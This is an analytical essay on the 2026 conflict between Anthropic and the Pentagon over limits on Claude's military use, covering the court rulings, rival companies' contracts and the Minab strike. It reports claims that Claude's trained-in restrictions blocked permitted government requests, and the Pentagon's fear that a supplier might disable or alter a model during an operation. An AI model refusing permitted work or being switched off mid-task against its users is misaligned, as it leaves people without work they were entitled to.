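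Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

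Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The formal letter of designation arrived the same day.

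### The case for each side

The government's main principle is strong, because the president and Congress, who are responsible for the armed forces, are elected and Anthropic is not. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and its officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. A supplier that can forbid lawful uses gains some control over military operations, and other suppliers might use that control for worse reasons than Anthropic's. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

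Michael also had practical objections. He says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition, an arrangement he considered useless to an officer facing incoming missiles. In a four-page memo, he argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

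Anthropic agreed that the military should make military decisions. But it argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and a manufacturer is well placed to judge that about its own product. It also argued that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI can do. Agencies can lawfully buy Americans' personal data in bulk, so a contract allowing all lawful uses could permit much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree.

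Most of the government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, and Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, said it was free to do so. The argument doesn't justify barring a company that makes tyres for army trucks from using Claude in its accounts department. The Justice Department did not defend that part of Hegseth's order. It told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

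### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under one of them. Lin suspended the ban within weeks, as Parloff reported for the legal publication Lawfare, and ruled for Anthropic in her final judgment on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

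| Question | Lin, California | Majority, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech: did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes. Officials wanted to make an example of a critic | No. They excluded it for refusing a contract term |
| Due process: did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No. It should have had one before the penalty | Yes. Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough |
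| The statute: is Anthropic the kind of risk Congress meant? | No | Yes |
| Evidence: did the government have good enough reasons? | No. The decision was arbitrary | Yes. It had "ample support" |

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his own authority.

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The other covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as close to "control". On that reading, Anthropic's motives don't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant deceptive,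 hostile acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The judges also stressed different facts. Lin found that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what users ask it, which the government no longer disputed. The D.C. Circuit's majority pointed to restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. This happened to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

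Both accounts can be true. Anthropic can't sabotage a model already in use, but it shapes how the next one will behave, and the Pentagon's tests might miss a refusal that happens only in rare circumstances. But the same is true of any AI supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. In California, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said in the press.

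The majority's reading is awkward for anyone who hopes that AI will refuse to help with a coup. A developer would have to train its models to refuse, and a defence secretary who found that unreasonable might then be able to call the developer a supply chain risk, even if its motives were good.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements point to different threats. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that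 it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now both rulings stand, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's judgment blocks the wider ban.

### What the other companies accepted

Altman announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February, hours after the ban. OpenAI's contract permits all lawful purposes but rules out using its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. An amendment a few days later prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans. OpenAI runs the models on its own cloud systems and keeps control of their safety filters. In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

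If those filters work, OpenAI has more power to block a military request than Anthropic ever had, since Anthropic handed over its models and could no longer see how they were used. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's filters in the same week that it called Anthropic a security risk. Perhaps it objected less to a company having the technical power to block requests than to a company claiming the right to do so.

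Other companies asked for less. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work. In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported terms, Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but the company cannot veto lawful military decisions. Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers' approach and filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

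Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models by September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow. Anthropic's refusal therefore seems to have changed the Pentagon's suppliers much more than its capabilities.

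A company's limits are weak because a government buying AI needs only one willing supplier, whereas someone planning a coup needs many people to cooperate. If four companies each had a 70% chance of insisting on a limit, and decided independently, the chance that all four would insist would be about 24%.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. Google worked on it until thousands of its employees protested in 2018, and other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work. Palantir's current Maven system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and helps officers find and rank targets.

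The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. The phase-out period let the military keep using Claude, which reportedly ran inside Maven. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but many teams worked at once and planners had probably picked many of the targets in advance.

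One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The public still does not know whether Maven suggested the school as a target, whether Claude processed any of the intelligence, or how long anyone spent checking it.

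Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

Bad intelligence can cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on outdated maps. But AI can make the same mistake more likely if it produces targets faster than officers can check them. Requiring a human to approve each strike achieves little if that person has only a minute to check the target.

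If an officer did approve the Minab strike, neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented it, because the school was not in America and the weapon was not fully autonomous. Amodei's uncertainty also fits Lin's finding that Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Without that information, the company can't tell whether the Pentagon is keeping to the contract, let alone exercise the "veto power" over military operations that Hegseth accused it of seeking.

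### Who enforces the limits

The entente strategy depends on AI developers being willing to supply democratic governments with their best models. The US government instead drove away Anthropic, whose chief executive has made the fullest case for arming democracies with AI, and in June it made the company withdraw its best models for 19 days. The military probably lost little, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and Google. It would lose much more if the company the government drove away were far ahead of the rest. But a government with no substitute would also have more reason to use the Defense Production Act to take the model without its maker's limits.

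The two sides never completely stopped working together. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

Anthropic could refuse to sell, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying similar AI elsewhere. The two courts considered only whether the government had punished the company lawfully, not whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Congress could decide that, but the measure it was considering in July was narrower. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a draft defence bill would stop the government from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. This would protect a company that refused, but the Pentagon could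 still buy from its competitors. To bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers, Congress would have to restrict the uses themselves, as Amodei proposed in June.

The dispute may be weak evidence of how democracies usually treat AI developers. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company, the quarrel peaked on the eve of a war, and another administration might have changed suppliers quietly. The Pentagon's refusal to accept the two limits also does not prove that it planned to break them.

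The dispute also gives some support to the view that powerful AI is safer in the hands of democracies. Anthropic sued its own government, and a judge ruled in its favour and called the government's measures "illegal and baseless". A Chinese company that defied the army could not expect such a ruling. But in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation before hearing the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed the needs of a military at war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". By the time the court ruled in September, the Pentagon had replaced Claude in most of its classified work.
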